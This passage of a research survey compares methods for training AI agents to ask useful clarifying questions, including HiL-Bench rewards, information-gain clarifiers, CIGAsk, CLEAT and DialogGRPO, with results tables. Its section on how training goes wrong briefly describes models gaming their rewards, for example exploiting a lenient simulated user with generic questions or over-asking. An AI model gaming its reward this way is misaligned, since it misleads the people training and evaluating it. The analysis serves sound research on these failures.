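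The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the study didn't compare models trained with and without ratings of single replies. A low rate of asking is also less worrying in a chatbot than in an agent. Someone who asks a chatbot for a laptop recommendation may be happy to get a quick answer and correct it.

### Scoring the conversation that follows

Researchers first tried judging a question by what came after it. STaR-GATE (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) has a model practise on simulated conversations, keeps those whose questions make a good, personalised answer more likely, and trains the model on them. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) points out that this method does not credit each question separately, so it can reinforce a useless question that appears in a good conversation.

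In 2025, Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question. According to M R and colleagues, the method ranks highest the clarifying question whose answer most helps the model work out what each user meant. A rater who saw only the clarifying question would have to guess how much its answer would help.

CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues, 2025) also simulates the rest of the conversation. Its reward combines task performance, efficiency and engagement. Its developers tested it with real people on writing tasks. Rewarding engagement is risky because a friendly question may keep a user talking without helping them.

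Most of the 2026 methods use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The methods differ mainly in how they score a question.

### A reward for each relevant question

Trinh and colleagues trained a model on HiL-Bench tasks, which each have several planted gaps. They rewarded questions individually instead of using Ask-F1 as the reward, because a single score at the end of a long task gives the model little information about which questions earned it. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had asked about.

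Suppose the savings task leaves out four details: when the user needs the cash, which of two current accounts to debit, how much to leave in that account for rent, and which bank the user refuses to deal with. Three attempts at the task would score as follows.

| What the agent does | Reward for questions | Reward for coverage | Total | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing and opens the deposit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
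| Asks when the user needs the cash, then guesses the rest | 0.3 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.55 | 40% |
| Asks about the cash and the current account, plus five irrelevant questions | 2 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0.60 | 36% |

The agent that asked seven questions gets the highest reward, although it scores lower on Ask-F1 than the agent that asked one. With four gaps, finding another adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, enough to offset the penalties for five irrelevant questions. A question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance (0.1 / 0.65) of finding a new gap. Trinh and colleagues made the rewards larger than the penalties to encourage the model to try out questions. That suits a model that rarely asks, but it would be too lenient for one that already asks a lot.

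The agent that asked no questions receives no reward even if its guesses were right, so the reward doesn't encourage lucky guesses. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent finishes the job. An agent could ask four perfect questions and receive a reward of 2.2 without moving the $20,000.

In separate runs for database and software tasks, Qwen3 32B was trained on 120 tasks and then tested on 30 new ones. After training, it asked about more of the missing information, a larger share of its questions were relevant, and it solved more tasks. Training on either kind of task also improved its questions on the other kind, though by less. Trinh and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill rather than rules about databases.

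The improvement in relevance is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the model just learned to ask more. But the test had only 30 tasks, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points. Both sets of tasks also used the same question tool and deliberately left out the same kinds of information. Every training task had something missing, so the model never practiced handling a complete request without asking questions.

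### Rewarding what an answer reveals

Someone has to write the list of gaps for each HiL-Bench task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead score a question by how much the user's reply helps a model predict what the user wanted. They train a small, separate model, called a clarifier, rather than the agent itself. The clarifier monitors the agent's work and, after each tool result, either asks the user a question or decides that none is needed.

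A model scores a question by estimating how likely each word of the user's true goal is before and after the user replies. The reward is the rise in the average log-probability per word, so a rise from −1.5 to −1.2 earns 0.3. Saying nothing earns 0. If the exchange adds only clutter, the prediction gets worse and the reward is negative, so the method doesn't need a separate penalty for needless questions.

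Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on shop tasks from τ-bench and tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, average success over the two sets was 15.4% without a clarifier, 14.9% with the untrained one and 17.8% with the trained one. The trained clarifier also asked fewer questions, 1.3 per task instead of 4.2. Across five agents, it raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%.

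These differences are small. With the clarifier, Qwen3-8B solved about two more shop tasks and one or two more airline tasks than without one. It solved only 18.0% of tasks even when it had the user's full intent from the start, so better questions could hardly have helped it more. DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger agent, improved from 33.3% to 39.7% with the trained clarifier. It did just as well with an untrained 8-billion-parameter clarifier (39.6%), but the untrained clarifier asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

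The researchers also tried having a language model rate the quality of each question. The resulting clarifier did as well as theirs on shop tasks, with a success rate of 18.3%, but on airline tasks it lowered the rate from 14.3% with no clarifier to 8.0%. Fifty tasks are too few for the exact figure to be reliable, but the result suggests that a question can look good to a judge without helping the agent. Ratings of single replies have the same weakness.

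### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, rewards the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. The tasks are questions about a table or a passage, or general knowledge questions, and each one has a label that marks it as ambiguous or clear. The model gets a bonus or penalty that depends on the label:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
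|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The reward for how well it asks is similar to the clarifier's, but it uses the correct answer instead of the user's goal:

Gain = log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question's score is about 0.42. The model also gets a score for its final answer, based on how many words that answer shares with the correct one.

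In one task, a simulated user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. These are the results on the financial questions:

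| Method | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| ReAct prompt | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitates example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without the gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
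| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The model asked questions mainly because of the bonus. The gain made those questions more useful, and answers after a question scored 0.768 with the gain and 0.700 without it. But nearly half of the improvement over imitation, from 0.581 to 0.683, came from rewarding correct answers alone, and with only that reward the model hardly asked any questions.

CIGAsk would ask many needless questions, although Li and colleagues call it strongly selective. Out of 100 financial questions, about 16 are ambiguous. The model would ask for clarification on about 14 of those and 22 of the clear ones, so about 60% of its requests would be unnecessary. It asked less often on two sets of trivia questions that it had not trained on, requesting clarification for 5.6% and 9.4% of them.

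The model that calculates the gain has to stay fixed during training. When Li and colleagues let the model being trained score its own clarifying questions, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous questions. Each update to the model also changed the scoring, so the model had no steady target to learn from.

### Comparing asking with going ahead

A reward for information gain can favour questions whose answers don't affect what the agent should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much a question improves the final result.

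The CLEAT method stops a practice task at some point and runs the rest several times for the same simulated user. In some runs the agent must first ask a particular question, and in the others it continues without that requirement. The value of the question is the difference between the two groups' average results.

Suppose savers end up $155 better off on average when the agent is made to ask about April first, after subtracting the $5 cost of asking, and $40 better off when it decides for itself whether to ask. Making it ask is then worth $115. Later in training, the agent may have learned to ask about April by itself. Savers would then average $155 either way, and making it ask would add nothing. Because the value depends on what the agent can already do, Huang and colleagues keep measuring it as the agent improves.

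The measurements train both the agent, which learns from the result of each run, and a small controller, which learns to predict the value of a question without extra runs. In use, the controller scores a list of things the agent could ask about. If the best one has a predicted value above zero, the controller has the agent ask about it. Otherwise the agent goes ahead, though it may still ask a question of its own.

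Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and compared CLEAT with other ways of deciding when to ask. The table shows four of their ten tests. IN3 checks whether an agent asks about incomplete instructions and goes ahead with complete ones. The other columns show how well the agent did the task.

| Method | Travel planning | IN3 | Airline service | Shop service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.7% | 65.7% | 23.8% | 20.9% |
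| ReAct prompt | 28.7% | 71.0% | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| Estimates value of information, no training | 49.2% | 71.9% | 31.7% | 27.5% |
| Trained on information gain | 43.8% | 66.7% | 25.0% | 18.0% |
| Trained on final results | 42.3% | 66.1% | 24.3% | 27.5% |
| Imitates demonstrations | 50.5% | 77.5% | 25.8% | 26.8% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 84.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |

CLEAT came first in all ten tests. Its lead was wide on travel planning and IN3 but often small elsewhere. On airline tasks, the best competing method (which is not in the table) reached 33.3%, and results varied by two or three points between runs.

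The agent retained most of the benefit without the controller, still scoring 59.5% on travel planning. Keeping the controller fixed from the start of training lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests, which supports the argument that a question's value changes as the agent learns.

CLEAT comes closest to training an agent on the value-of-information rule. But the rule assumes the agent will make the best use of every answer, while CLEAT measures what the agent being trained would do with the answer. If that agent asked about April and then opened the deposit regardless, the question would be worth −$5 by CLEAT's measure.

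### Training on everyday requests

Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that asks good questions about any subject, so they built their training data from requests that people had made to a real assistant. They started with more than 100,000 requests and kept 4,930 that were detailed enough to have details removed. For example, they changed "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" to "Help me work on this article". The model has to recover the missing details by asking questions.

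Running a simulated user throughout training is expensive, so their method, DialogGRPO, prepares the conversations in advance:

1. A strong model that knows the missing details proposes several questions.
2. A simulated user answers each of them, and the process repeats from every new point in the conversation.
3. When two conversations have uncovered the same details, the method treats them as one from then on. This saves working out the same continuation twice.
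4. Each question earns points for the details it uncovers at once, plus the average score of the conversations that can follow it.
5. Training makes the model more likely to choose the questions that scored above the alternatives at the same point.

The score for what follows a question matters when that question is useful mainly because it prepares for another. In Boutilier's example, an agent has to ask two questions before either is useful. Without this score, the model's final answers covered less of what users wanted, although it uncovered nearly as many details per question.

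This table shows how often versions of Qwen3.5-27B asked a question:

| Method | Goal vague | Goal and details vague | Request complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that encourages asking | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that plans questions without training | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Imitates the best prepared conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
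| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask more often, but it asked about complete requests slightly more often than about those with a vague goal. Both trained versions could tell the two kinds of request apart. Most of that improvement came from imitation, but in the CIGAsk experiments a model trained by imitation never asked. How well imitation works probably depends on which conversations the model copies.

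Zhang and colleagues also scored how well the final answers covered what the user wanted, from 0 to 1. DialogGRPO raised this score from 0.49 to 0.64 on requests with a vague goal. The score rose about as much on complete requests, from 0.58 to 0.74, even though the agent rarely asked questions about them, so training must also have improved the answers in ways unrelated to asking. The score rose more, from 0.38 to 0.67, on requests that had both a vague goal and missing details, and the questions probably helped with those.

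The skill transferred only partly to AmbigQA, another set of ambiguous questions. The trained model asked for clarification on 16.3% of them, up from 1.1% but far below 88%. The model may have learned to recognise the vagueness that comes from deleting parts of a request, rather than ambiguity in general.

### How training can go wrong

A model rewarded for asking may start to ask about everything, which can make its answers worse. On the financial questions, the method that always asks first did worse than a model that never asked. Including complete requests in training helps, but only if the penalty for a needless question is large enough. With CIGAsk's penalty, the model still asked for clarification on about a quarter of the clear questions.

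A model may also learn to exploit the simulated user. Deng and colleagues warn that if the user reveals the goal in reply to any question, the clarifier can earn the reward by asking something generic. They trained their clarifier with a simulated user that gives details only in response to a specific, relevant question. This probably makes the questions better, but real people are often more forthcoming. For example, a saver who is asked "Anything I should know?" might mention the tuition bill.

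When Li and colleagues removed the bonus from CIGAsk, the model's attempts to ask went wrong about twice as often. In many of these attempts, the model answered its own question or restated the request without asking anything.

All the 2026 methods require knowing what the user left out. HiL-Bench uses a list of gaps, the clarifier's reward uses the user's true goal, and CIGAsk needs the correct answer and an ambiguity label. CLEAT needs to replay a conversation with the same user several times, which is impossible with a real person.

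Li and colleagues suggest that a model could replace the ambiguity labels by measuring how much its own sampled answers disagree. That would have the same problem that Richter and Papadakis found with programs, where a model's attempts often agreed but were all wrong. Deleting details from complete requests, as Zhang and colleagues did, is more reliable, but it only covers details that somebody wrote down. It can't teach a model to ask about a preference that the user forms after seeing the options.

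HiL-Bench gives a relevant question the same 0.3 whether it prevents a wrong file name or a lost deposit. Scoring the results in money would fix this, and CLEAT could use such a score without other changes because it already compares final results.

### Whether the skill carries over to real people

The best evidence comes from a study of image requests by M R and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B only with simulated users and then tested it on people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded the model for the share it recovered. When it could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% before training. When it couldn't ask, it recovered 13.6%, compared with 14.8% before, so training had improved its asking but not its guessing.

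The 76 participants each tried to recreate photographs by describing them and answering questions. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per image, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. They also read and wrote more, because the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer. The finished images were slightly closer to the photographs. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the questions raised the score by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one.

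M R and colleagues had both models ask a question at every turn until the participant stopped them, so the study tested what the models asked but not whether they could tell when to ask. In simulations where the trained models could decide when to stop, they stopped too soon, and the share of missing details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. During training, either the number of questions was fixed or the user ended the conversation, so the models never practiced deciding when to stop.

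M R and colleagues also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who might stop answering at any point. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones. When both had a fixed number of questions, it recovered 65.9% of the details and the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

The participants could look at the photograph whenever they liked, so they always had an answer, but a saver may not know whether they will need the money. The participants also could lose only a $2 bonus. A model can learn from simulated users to ask better questions, which is encouraging, but nobody in these studies trained an agent that way and then let it act with real people's money.

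### Training, calculation and prompting

Prompting is the easiest way to change how often an agent asks, and a developer can try it in an afternoon. The Codex results on HiL-Bench show that the effect can be large. But in tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, prompting made models ask more without making them more selective. Those models were fairly small, and a stronger one may follow an instruction like "ask only if the answer would change what you do" more sensibly.

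Methods that calculate the value of a question, such as REVOIR, need no training and let the user set how heavily to weigh an interruption. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a simple method of this kind did better than training on final results in travel planning, IN3 and airline service. It did worse than CLEAT on every test, but a 4-billion-parameter model made its estimates, and a larger model would probably make better ones. The calculation takes extra computing every time the agent considers asking a question.

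Training moves most of that work to the beginning. CIGAsk's training took about 22 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A trained model may even need less computing than it did before training. For example, M R and colleagues' trained model generated about 2,700 tokens (words or parts of words) per image, roughly half as many as the untrained one.

Training fixes how readily the agent asks, which is a drawback because someone who is happy to answer questions in the evening may not want any during a meeting. A model that learned one average penalty for interrupting can't adjust by itself. Li and colleagues mention a method by Berant and colleagues (2025) that trains a model to respond to a penalty supplied with the request. Developers could also adjust CLEAT, whose controller predicts a value for each question. They could raise the threshold for asking above zero when the user is busy and keep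 it at zero before a transfer that the agent can't undo.
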